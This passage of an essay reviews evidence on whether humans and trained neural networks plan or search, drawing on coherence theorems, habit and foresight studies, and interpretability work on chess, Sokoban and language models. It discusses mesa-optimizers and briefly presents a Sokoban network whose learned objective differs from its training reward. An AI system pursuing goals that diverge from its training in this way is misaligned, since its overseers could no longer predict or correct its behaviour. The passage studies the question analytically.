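A much larger dispute is over whether capable agents would keep such inconsistencies. Yudkowsky argued in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) that inconsistent agents pursue *dominated strategies*, meaning that another strategy would have served them better by their own standards. This can happen even when nobody is exploiting the inconsistency. In one example, a hospital administrator called Robert wants only to save as many lives as possible. He can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $10,000 on hygiene training that saves 100. If he buys the transplant and refuses the training, he could have saved more people with less money. Apart from complications when an option is too large for the budget, he is letting people die unnecessarily unless his spending fits some consistent price per life.

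The argument doesn't determine what Robert should want. If he values a child's life as much as five old people's, he can sensibly save two children instead of eight old people. He also doesn't need to have a price in mind, only to act as if he had one.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he thought a powerful AI might still look consistent to people, because they couldn't find its mistakes. If he is right, people who want to predict such an AI should treat it as if it had a single utility function.

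Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023, posted as EJT) that no theorem proves what people in AI safety had claimed, that an agent will pursue a dominated strategy unless its choices fit a utility function. The best-known candidate, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, proves that an agent's choices fit a utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but not that an agent who violates the axioms will pursue a dominated strategy.

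Thornley concentrated on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be exactly indifferent between them. Someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*.

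A gap can lead to a loss if the person gives up the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. They can avoid this with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg, they would refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. Thornley showed that this policy never requires an agent to act against a preference if the agent knows which trades are coming, thinks ahead and has transitive strict preferences. An agent can therefore avoid dominated strategies without having a utility function.

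The limits of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem don't by themselves refute Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, because the essay doesn't mention the theorem, as a reviewer pointed out in reply to some of its commenters. It is also unclear how much incompleteness Thornley's policy preserves. A reader of *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, a formal follow-up, suspected that an agent using such a policy would pick a plan when switched on and then behave as if its preferences were complete.

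Thornley's reply shows that avoiding losses doesn't require a single utility function. The policy doesn't help the professor, whose preferences are circular, because it assumes that strict preferences are transitive. The reply also doesn't settle how strong the pressure towards consistency is in practice. The student who lost 149 points could have stopped trading without changing any of his preferences.

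Some evidence suggests that greater ability doesn't automatically bring more consistent behaviour. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models released in 2025 the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias (giving the same wrong answer every time) and variance (giving a different wrong answer each time). The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less.

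These results are only indirect evidence about goals, because a model that always tries to answer correctly may still make different guesses when it doesn't know the answer. But the results do count against assuming that larger models will become consistent in everything they do.

### Planning against instinct

An inconsistent person may contain a more consistent planner. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the "I" who exerts willpower is a module in the mind that makes long-term plans for abstract goals and competes with simpler instincts. Which one wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on how well each has been rewarded in the past.

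Alexander's account explains a broken resolution differently from hyperbolic discounting. Under the discounting formula, a person who takes the 100 has come to prefer it. In Alexander's account, the planner may want the 110 throughout but be overridden by an instinct. Someone who eats a whole bag of crisps while wishing they would stop fits his account better. If he is right, the planner's goals could be quite consistent even though the person's behaviour is not.

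Alexander said he didn't know how true this story was. One of his doubts was that people consciously feel both the urge to eat and the wish to resist it, so the planner can't be the whole of the conscious self.

Alexander also applied this idea to AI. A system in training might learn reflexes first and develop a planner later. The planner would at first be worse than the reflexes at most things, so the system would learn to rely mainly on the reflexes. With more training, it should rely more on the planner, but the reflexes might still control its behavior in some situations. He expected single-minded AIs to arrive eventually, but thought that AIs with weak wills might come first.

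### Goals that change

People can plan well, but their goals change. Someone may plan skilfully for ten years to become a surgeon, lose interest in medicine and then plan just as skilfully to open a restaurant. An observer who assumed that the first goal was permanent would expect them to keep applying for hospital jobs. A system that plans well therefore doesn't necessarily have a fixed goal.

But a change in behaviour doesn't always mean a change in goal. The adviser went to three different places for the same reason. If the surgeon had always wanted to be admired, and had come to think chefs were admired more, their goal would have stayed the same.

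A planner may also try to stop its goals from changing, as a person does by refusing an addictive drug. People can do this only to a limited extent, but a machine that could edit its own program might do it far more thoroughly. The fact that people's goals change is therefore a reason to check whether a system's goals last, but not to expect them to change.

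## How much people plan, and how much they react or follow habit

People meet Byrnes's foresight-based definition if they plan at least sometimes, but the forum debate did not settle how often they do. Psychologists have measured planning with laboratory games in which planning and habit lead to different choices. They have also interrupted people during ordinary days to ask what they were doing and thinking.

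### Winning by the unlikely route

The best-known laboratory game is the two-step task. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues had 17 people each play 201 rounds of it.

Each round began with a choice between two Tibetan characters, here called A and B. A led to one coloured screen, say green, 70% of the time and to another, say blue, 30% of the time. B had the reverse odds. Each screen then offered two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drifted slowly, so the players had to keep learning.

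When a player picks A, lands on blue by the unlikely route and wins, the next choice helps show how the player learns. A model-free learner, which stores only how rewarding each option has been, becomes more likely to pick A again. A model-based learner, which predicts where each option leads, should switch to B, which is more likely to lead to blue. Suppose the player had estimated a 50% chance of winning on either screen, and the win raises the estimate for blue to 70%. The estimated chance of winning is now 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 70% = 56% with A and 64% with B.

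The players used both strategies. They tended to repeat a first choice that had ended in a win, but less so when they had won by the unlikely route. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two strategies to each person's choices, the median weight was 61% for model-free learning and 39% for model-based learning. Brain scans showed that signals in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, also reflected both kinds of learning, in proportions that matched the players' choices. The team had expected these signals to reflect only model-free learning.

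The 39% is a weight in a formula that blends both strategies in every choice, so it doesn't mean that people planned 39% of their decisions. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original game gave people no real incentive to plan, and that researchers later built a version that rewarded planning more.

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised a more serious challenge after setting out to study habits with a similar task. They report in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task* that rewards sometimes had a negative effect that neither kind of learning could explain. They concluded that the players had misunderstood the game, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for the unlikely routes. According to their 2018 poster, 21 players had a version about magic carpets and 24 had one about spaceships.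 With the story, the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Feher da Silva and Hare explained how the earlier results could have misled people. They simulated players who always planned but misunderstood the game, and these players looked like a mixture of planners and habit learners. The opposite mistake is also possible. In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018), they showed that in some variants of the game, a purely model-free player, who does no planning, produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

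The reinterpretation suggests that people plan more than the 39% implied, at least in this game. It doesn't show that they rarely rely on habit elsewhere, since a few hundred rounds of an unfamiliar game give people much less practice than years of making coffee in the same kitchen. Changing the instructions also had a large effect, so how much people plan depends on the situation. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) studied this directly with another two-stage game and concluded that people adjust their strategy to suit the environment.

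### How far ahead people look

The two-step task needs only one step of prediction. Longer plans are harder because the possibilities multiply.

When people plan, they abandon some lines of thought early. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, had people choose sequences of moves that brought gains and losses. The players stopped evaluating a sequence as soon as it included a large loss. This saves effort but can make them miss a good plan. If one path loses 70 and then gains 140, while another gains 20 twice, a player who stops at the loss will take the second path and end up 30 worse off. Huys and colleagues found that the players kept pruning even when it was overwhelmingly counterproductive, and that an ordinary dislike of losses didn't explain it. They described the pruning as a reflex. On that account, the players were planning, but they ruled out some plans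 by reflex.

Board games allow much deeper plans. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a larger relative of tic-tac-toe in which players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They built a program that scores positions by simple features, such as three pieces in a line, and searches ahead along the most promising moves. Like people, it discards moves that look bad and sometimes overlooks a feature. They then fitted the program to each player.

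In games between 40 people, the fitted program predicted about 41% of the moves exactly, far more than guessing would. It also partly predicted how long people would think and where they would look. When 30 observers who knew the game watched sequences of moves, they could tell people from programs only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The program matched people's play best when it searched four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves. In an experiment with 30 people, estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions. Their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, also used in chess. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed about 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 randomly chosen users of a phone version who had played at least 100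 games.

These estimates of planning depth are probably too high. The players reported looking less far ahead, and earlier studies also found lower numbers. The program often keeps searching after its decision is settled, whereas people tend to stop. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave it a rule for stopping early, the estimates fell. The later moves in a person's plan are also vaguer than the first few. The finding that depth increases with practice is more secure, since it appeared with several versions of the program.

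Beginners seem to look much less far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play one another at 40 unfamiliar board games and tic-tac-toe. No one played the same game twice. Collins and colleagues compared the 9,892 moves with three programs: one moved at random, one looked a single move ahead, and one looked about five moves ahead. The one-move program predicted people's choices best overall, and in a mixture of the three it accounted for more than half the play of 243 of the 302 people. The five-move program also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so the two differed in more than depth. Late in a game, when fewer squares were free, deeper programs predicted people's moves about as well as the one-move program.

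Looking even one move ahead can satisfy Byrnes's definition. A beginner uses foresight when they picture a piece on a square, see that it would block the opponent, and put it there for that reason.

People can also look further ahead when a problem requires it. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes puzzles in which players collected gems and had to plan between one and eight steps ahead. At every level, the program that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle best matched people's initial plans. A person who looks only one move ahead in a new game may therefore be saving effort rather than reaching the limit of their ability.

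### Three or four options

Barnett supported his view that humans are not mesa-optimizers with a guess that the brain considers at most three or four alternatives. Research on skilled decisions suggests that his number was about right. In *Take the First* (2003), Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players videos of attacks, stopping each video at a moment of decision. The players named the first action that came to mind, then any others they could think of, and finally chose one. They typically came up with only two or three actions, and the earlier ones tended to be better.

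Experts under pressure may consider only one option at a time. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced fire commanders and concluded that they rarely compared options side by side. They recognised the type of fire, thought of one response and, if there was time, imagined how it would go. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the response or thought of another.

This supports Barnett's view that people use heuristics to come up with a few good candidates, but it doesn't show that people fail to plan. A commander who imagines sending a crew onto a roof, predicts that the roof will collapse and sends them to a window instead has chosen between two actions by their predicted outcomes. The commander would not be planning if they did the first thing that came to mind without imagining the result.

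Considering only a few options at each step can also lead to a long search. A player who considers three moves at every turn, for both sides, has 81 sequences to examine when looking four turns ahead. People may not examine all of them, but we can't tell how much they searched from the number of options they considered at one decision.

Collins and colleagues found a similarly small number when people judged games they had never played. They asked 238 people to read the rules and estimate how likely the first player was to win. The answers were spread out as if each person had imagined about five to seven games and based the estimate on the results. This suggests that people can make a reasonable prediction from a few rough simulations, but it doesn't test Barnett's guess directly, because the figure counts imagined games and not options.

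The number also isn't fixed. Someone choosing a flat can list twenty in a spreadsheet. Most decisions don't justify the trouble.

### Habits by the hour

Games are designed to make people think, so studies of games can't show how often people plan on an ordinary day. For *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002) gave students at Texas A&M University watches that chimed every hour. At each chime, the students wrote down what they were doing, what they were thinking about, how often they did this activity and whether they usually did it in the same place. Seventy students kept this diary for one day, and another 209 kept it for two.

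Wood and colleagues counted an activity as a habit if the student did it nearly every day and usually in the same location. By this standard, 35% of the activities in the first study and 43% in the second were habits. The second figure may be higher because students in the second study could list everything they were doing at each chime, and people may forget to mention a habit if they can list only one activity. Washing, dressing, going to bed and getting up were the most habitual.

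The students' minds wandered more during habitual activities. In the first study, they were thinking about something else, such as a maths test while driving home, during 60% of these activities and 29% of others. The gap was smaller in the second study (51% and 36%).

This fits the idea that habits run without much thought, but the definition of a habit here depends only on frequency and place. A student who studies in the library every afternoon, but would go elsewhere if it became noisy, has a habit by this definition and may still be choosing the library for the results they expect. The diaries can't show what the students would have done if the results had changed. Devaluation tests measure this in rats.

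In *How habitual is everyday life*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) separated two roles of habit that earlier estimates had combined. Habit can start an action, as when someone goes for a run because it is seven o'clock, or help carry it out, as when the runner's legs move without attention. Six times a day for a week, 105 people in Britain and Australia reported what they were doing. Habit had started 65% of the activities and helped carry out 88%. But 76% of the activities also matched what the person intended.

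The 88% figure is less striking than it looks. Silicon Canals, a news site that covered the study, points out that an action counted toward the figure even if habit helped with only part of it. Someone running an unfamiliar route, for example, has to watch for the next turn but doesn't think about each footstep.

The overlap between habit and intention is more informative:

| | Share of activities |
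|---|---|
| Started by habit and intended | 46% |
| Started by habit but not intended | 17% |
| Intended but not started by habit | 30% |

Habit and intention agreed far more often than they conflicted. CQUniversity's *Habit drives most daily actions, research reveals* (2025) gives the example of someone who decides each morning to eat overnight oats instead of cereal and eventually does so without deciding. The original choice may have involved foresight, and the habit still serves the goal. But on the hundredth morning the person may not be predicting anything, in which case eating the oats is not planning, even if it is sensible.

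Actions that people planned at the time are most likely to be found in the 30%, but that figure is not an estimate of how much people plan. Some of those actions may have followed a general intention formed weeks earlier, and some in the 46% may have included a quick check that the usual action still made sense.

All these figures also depend on people knowing why they act, and there is evidence that they often don't. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, followed the coffee drinking of 112 American students and ran an online experiment on helping behaviour with 809 adults. In both studies, the strength of people's habits predicted what they did at least as well as moods and other inner states, but people tended to overlook habit when they explained their behaviour. If the same bias affected the 2025 study, people may have reported more intention than they had.

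### Fifty-nine thoughts about the future

Another way to look for planning is to count people's thoughts about the future. In *Frequency, Characteristics and Functions of Future-oriented Thoughts in Daily Life*, D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden (2011) asked 16 young adults in Belgium to carry a notebook for a day and draw a line whenever they thought about their future. The totals ranged from 27 to 102 and averaged 59, or about one every 16 minutes for someone awake for 16 hours. The participants felt that the task made these thoughts slightly more frequent than usual.

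Each participant then described ten thoughts over the following days and gave the main purpose of each. Of the 160 thoughts, 84 were for planning an action and 28 for making a decision or setting a goal. Another 18 were daydreams or had no apparent purpose, and 16 were meant to comfort the participant. Thoughts about the next month were for planning more often than thoughts about later times were.

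If the same proportions held for the whole day, the average participant would have had about 31 planning thoughts. This figure is rough, because participants chose which ten thoughts to describe and may have preferred purposeful ones. But a later review of such research, *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, also supports the view that planning is the most common reason people imagine future events.

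Estimates of how much time people spend thinking about the future vary widely. D'Argembeau and colleagues cite an older survey in which people estimated that they spent 38% of their time doing so. When other researchers used a beeper to sample people's thoughts at random moments, only 12% were about the future. The survey figure may have been higher partly because people remember their plans better than their idle thoughts. The studies also defined a thought about the future in different ways. A moment spent looking for a pan, for example, may be part of a plan for dinner.

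In *Everyday Thoughts in Time*, Baumeister, Hofmann and colleagues (2020) used random sampling on a larger scale. They collected 6,686 reports of the most recent thought from one group over three days and 2,361 from another over two weeks. Thoughts about the present were frequent in both groups, thoughts about the future were common, and thoughts about the past were rare.

These studies counted the thoughts but did not test whether they affected what people did, so some of the thoughts may not have been part of any planning. Planning could also be more common than the counts suggest, because people may make some predictions too quickly to notice.

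### Catching a ball and following a target

People can also succeed by steering, without predicting where they will end up. A baseball outfielder, for example, can catch a high ball without working out where it will land, and this is easier than predicting the spot and running to it.

Let the ball travel forwards at a steady speed *u* and land after a time *T*. If air resistance is ignored, its height at time *t* is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from the landing point is *u*(*T* − *t*). For a fielder who is already standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball is its height divided by its distance:

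tan(angle) = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/(2*u*).

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, about 0.25 per second for a ball with a forward speed of 20 metres per second. If the rise speeds up, the ball will pass overhead and the fielder should run back. If the rise slows down, the ball will drop short and the fielder should run forwards. A fielder who keeps the rate steady reaches the landing point without knowing in advance where it is.

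McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that fielders do exactly this, because people are bad at judging acceleration. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball appears to travel in a straight line against the background, since straightness is easier to see than acceleration. A fielder who falls behind sees the ball's path begin to curve and changes course to straighten it. The fielders' running paths supported this idea.

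On either account, the fielder is a controller who keeps a perception at its target value, as Powers thought organisms do in general. But fielders who turn away from the ball to sprint towards the fence can't see it, so they must be relying on something else, possibly an estimate of where it will land. Deciding whether to attempt a catch or wait for the bounce may also involve foresight, since it depends on what would happen if the catch failed.

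Engineers have described human steering more exactly, because they needed to know how pilots would handle new aircraft. In a typical experiment, a person watches a dot that wanders unpredictably from the centre of a screen and uses a stick to bring it back. McRuer and Jex (1967), in *A Review of Quasi-Linear Pilot Models*, summarised the results in the *crossover model*. It treats the person and the machine as a single system and describes how that system responds to error at different frequencies:

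*PM* ≈ *k* e^(−*iωτ*)/(*iω*).

Here *P* is the person's response, *M* is the machine's, *ω* is the frequency of the movement, *τ* is the person's delay, and *i* is the square root of −1. Dividing by *iω* corresponds to adding up over time, and the exponential term corresponds to a delay. The same equation in terms of time is

rate of correction now = *k* × (error *τ* seconds ago).

Suppose *k* is 3 per second, *τ* is 0.2 seconds and the dot suddenly jumps 10 cm. After a delay of 0.2 seconds, the person and machine start moving the dot back at 30 cm per second, so 0.4 seconds after the jump it is 4 cm from the centre. Because they are always responding to errors that are 0.2 seconds old, they overshoot by about 1.2 cm before settling. If the person tried to correct much faster, with *k* at 8, the overshoots would grow until they lost control. In general, *k* × *τ* has to stay below about 1.57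 to keep control. The model is named after the frequency at which the correction becomes weaker than the error, which is set by *k*. With *k* at 3, the person can't keep up with a dot that swings back and forth much more often than once every two seconds.

The model applies to the person and machine together because people adapt to the machine. If the stick sets the dot's speed, a person only has to push it in proportion to the error. If the stick sets the dot's acceleration, they have to respond to how fast the error is changing, and so begin to push back before the dot reaches the centre. This is a limited form of anticipation that doesn't require the person to compare possible movements.

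When the target moves in a regular pattern, people can learn the pattern and move with the target with hardly any delay, which is better than the equation allows. So the equation describes people well mainly when they can't predict what is coming. These experiments show that a person can act as a controller with no plan for the next movement, much as the board games show that a person can search. Neither kind of experiment shows how often people do each in everyday life, where the same person may plan a journey and then steer the car.

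### Planning without picturing the future

Researchers can investigate whether planning requires a vivid idea of the future by studying people with damage to the hippocampus. This structure, deep in each side of the brain, is essential for forming memories of events. People who lose much of it on both sides have severe amnesia, and many also have trouble imagining things that have never happened.

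Hassabis and colleagues (2007) asked patients with amnesia to imagine scenes such as lying on a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. *From memory to prospection* reports that healthy people described detailed, connected scenes, while some patients could imagine only the sky. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* explains that the patients' main difficulty was fitting the parts of a scene together in space.

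Hippocampal damage doesn't always remove the ability to imagine scenes, so each patient has to be tested separately. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) discuss a man known as P01, who imagined scenes normally although he had dense amnesia and had lost half the volume of each hippocampus. He and a similar patient, Jon, showed activity in the hippocampal tissue that remained.

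Kwan and colleagues (2012) asked people with hippocampal amnesia, who could not imagine future events in detail, to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* reports that their choices were fairly normal. In a later study, prompting people to imagine spending the future reward made healthy people more willing to wait, but not the patients. Imagining a future reward seems to make it more attractive, but people don't seem to need to imagine it in order to value it. Rats may differ, since *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* reports that damage to the hippocampus makes them more impatient.

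These choices are only weak evidence that the patients meet Byrnes's definition. A patient who turns down $60 today for $100 next month has compared two outcomes and acted on the comparison. But the experimenter described both outcomes, so the patient didn't have to work out where either choice would lead. The patient might also have followed a simple rule, such as taking the larger amount unless the wait is very long.

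Mullally and Maguire (2014) provide better evidence in *Counterfactual thinking in patients with amnesia*. They asked patients with damage to both hippocampi how events might have gone differently, which requires changing one part of a story and working out what would have followed. On two such tasks, the patients did about as well as healthy people, although their thinking differed in subtler ways. The patients could rearrange the order of events and find plausible alternatives. Someone who can do this about the past presumably has the kind of world model that planning requires, even if they can't picture the scene.

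Amnesia still limits what such a person can plan. In the Iowa Gambling Test, players draw cards from several decks and must learn which ones pay best in the long run. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that patients with hippocampal damage never came to prefer the better decks, even with no delay between draws. They may have been able to compare the decks, but had not learned what to expect from each. A patient who is interrupted during a longer plan may also forget that there was a plan.

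*Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* reports that when the amnesic patient HM was asked in 1992 what he thought he would do the next day, he replied "whatever is beneficial". His answer expresses a goal but no prediction. He would not have met the foresight-based definition if he could never have said what any action would lead to, but the definition doesn't require a plan for tomorrow. Someone who takes a coat because they expect to get wet on the way to the car meets it, and a patient who can work out how a story might have ended differently can probably do that too.

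## Whether trained neural networks meet the definition

Nobody writes the algorithm inside a trained neural network, so researchers must experiment to find out whether it searches, predicts or does neither. In 2020 Demski divided the possibilities into mesa-searchers, which choose by searching through options, and mesa-controllers, which steer towards a goal without such a search. The internal-search definition covers only the searchers, as *Selection vs Control* had already pointed out.

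Demski noted that controllers sound less worrying, because something like a thermostat doesn't use a world model to work out a strategy. But a learned controller could make predictions without comparing options, like the missile that calculates its course from a formula. One reader expected simple tasks to produce controllers and complicated tasks to require some search, but wasn't sure, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played complicated video games well without any search built into them.

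### Why training might not produce a search

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gave a reason to expect trained neural networks to perform search. Training tends to favour simple algorithms, and a search can be a short way to produce complicated behaviour. For example, a chess program that looks ahead is far shorter than a list of the best move in every position.

Ivan Vendrov objected in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) that a short program can need a lot of computation to run. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. The program is only a few lines long, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different numbers. Human programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. That tradeoff isn't available in gradient descent, which adjusts a network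 that does a fixed amount of computation, so any computation used to compare options can't be used for better heuristics. Vendrov therefore thought that training might well produce a loose bundle of heuristics.

He also noted limits to this argument. It gives no reason to doubt that training produces controllers. Search might still do better where there are few regularities to exploit, as in randomly generated mazes. Evolution may also be a special case, because a genome has little room for a long list of rules and so favours compact algorithms.

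One reader asked why a network had to search either all the time or never, since it could learn heuristics that make its searches efficient. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. John Wentworth disputed the meaning of the word, defining search as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. In his view, checking every possible action is only the crudest version, and people solve hard problems mostly by thinking about subproblems and analogies. Vendrov replied that people who evaluate a few dozen possibilities are "not very search-like".

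Vendrov's argument works well against brute-force search but is much weaker against a search that considers only a few promising options. People usually seem to search in this more selective way.

### Working out an answer or recalling it

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* describes what a network might be doing instead of searching. It contrasts direct optimizers, which look for a high-scoring answer each time they need one, with amortized optimizers, which have learned a mapping from problems to solutions. An amortized optimizer does the computationally intensive work during training.

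A courier could compare possible routes every morning, or could have learned from thousands of earlier rounds what a good route looks like. Recalling a route is quicker on an ordinary day but, like a lookup table, may provide no answer in new circumstances.

One reader thought "direct optimizer" sounded almost the same as "mesa-optimizer". For a trained network, the two terms mostly overlap. Millidge's contrast is still useful because it explains how a network could give excellent answers without searching for them.

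The two methods also work together. The Go program AlphaGo used learned judgements to narrow its search, and the results of a search can be used to train a network. Game-playing networks are therefore a good test. Vendrov expected that the part of AlphaZero that proposes moves doesn't search by itself, but he was unsure because it learns to imitate the results of a search.

### Looking ahead in chess

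Leela Chess Zero has a similar design. It normally combines a neural network with a search that its programmers wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network processes each position once and still achieves a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

The team used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

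To test this, Jenner and colleagues altered each position slightly, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They ran the network on both versions and copied its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes, from the altered version into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square of the player's move after next (h4 in the example) impaired the network's choice of move far more than copying those for most other squares. In one layer, the effect on average was like cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%.

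They also found a component that often carries information from that later square back to the square of the first move. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. In another test, stopping the network from tracing where the piece could go after its later move greatly reduced its preference for the correct first move in 60% of the puzzles tested. This suggests that the network was using the later move's consequences and not just recalling a familiar sequence.

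Finally, they trained a probe, a simple program for reading information from a network's activations. It identified the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained copy of the network.

This is good evidence of foresight, but Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network therefore probably meets the foresight-based definition in some positions. Whether it meets the internal-search definition is less clear, because these experiments didn't identify a score that the network uses to choose between lines.

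Even when the network looks ahead, it doesn't always act on the result. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined 8,648 puzzles in which the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. Its look-ahead was working normally, but in 68% of these puzzles its final choice was a quiet move, one that neither captures a piece nor gives check. When Sandmann and colleagues weakened its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

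In those puzzles, a learned preference outweighed the prediction. Scott Alexander had similarly suggested that a trained system's reflexes might override its planner. Byrnes's "at least sometimes" allows for such failures, but they mean that finding a planning algorithm inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards. Its designers had not given it a world model.

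Bush and colleagues required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the plans read by the probes became more accurate.

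They then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and changed the network's activations to represent the long path. The network took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. Random changes of similar size worked about 30% of the time. In another 200 levels, they tried to make the player push a box along a longer route. This worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

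Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Certain activations represent a move in a particular direction from a particular square. The weights extend a path from one square to the next, so they encode part of what each move would do. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it. If two routes for a box conflict, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other.

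This network clearly meets the foresight-based definition. It predicts where moves lead, evaluates alternative routes and chooses one that reaches a target, and changing its plan changes its behavior. It is also the best candidate here for the internal-search definition. Taufeeque and colleagues compared the path activations to a value function, a rule that scores possible actions, and concluded that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

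I think that conclusion is reasonable, although the definition may have been written with a more unified objective in mind. The scores are spread over the board, and some of the network's preferences come from the way it builds paths. For example, training penalised every step, but the activations don't represent the length of a path. The network usually takes the shorter path only because its two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. This is a harmless example of a system whose objective differs from the reward it was trained on.

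The result also fits Vendrov's exception for mazes, because Sokoban levels vary and offer few reliable shortcuts. It doesn't show how often training produces planners elsewhere. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man, but left open whether any general type of network could learn to plan in any environment.

### Choosing the rhyme first

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it might write a line of verse without planning how the line will end. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

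Patterns of activation for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these patterns and strengthened the one for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green". The change had this effect only when made at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it.

Lindsey and colleagues found such patterns in about half the poems they examined. Their method uses a simplified copy of the model and gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They therefore presented the case as proof that the mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how common it is.

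The experiment shows foresight, since the ending the model expects affects how it writes the line. There is weaker evidence that the model compared "rabbit" with "habit" by the lines they would produce, and the researchers didn't identify an objective it used to choose between them. The model probably meets the foresight-based definition here, but the experiment doesn't establish that it meets the internal-search definition.

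In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set a stricter standard and applied it to Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. A representation of a future word counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. For example, when a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", its representation of "accountant" should cause it to write "an" and then "accountant". Of the five models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion weights, met this standard consistently. Smaller models sometimes wrote "there are 1 dog", although they could work out the number. Removing the activation patterns for the planned word made successful models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those patterns helped models that had failed.

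Planning a whole line was harder. The larger Qwen-3 models found a rhyme more than half the time and often identified it early, but they seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

Larger models also carry more readable information about the coming rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes used to predict the rhyming word at the line break and at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, accuracy was higher at the line break, by 0.11 in a model with 1 billion weights and by 0.38 in one with 27 billion. But a probe's success doesn't prove that the model plans. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict the future output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6.

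### Plans written out in words

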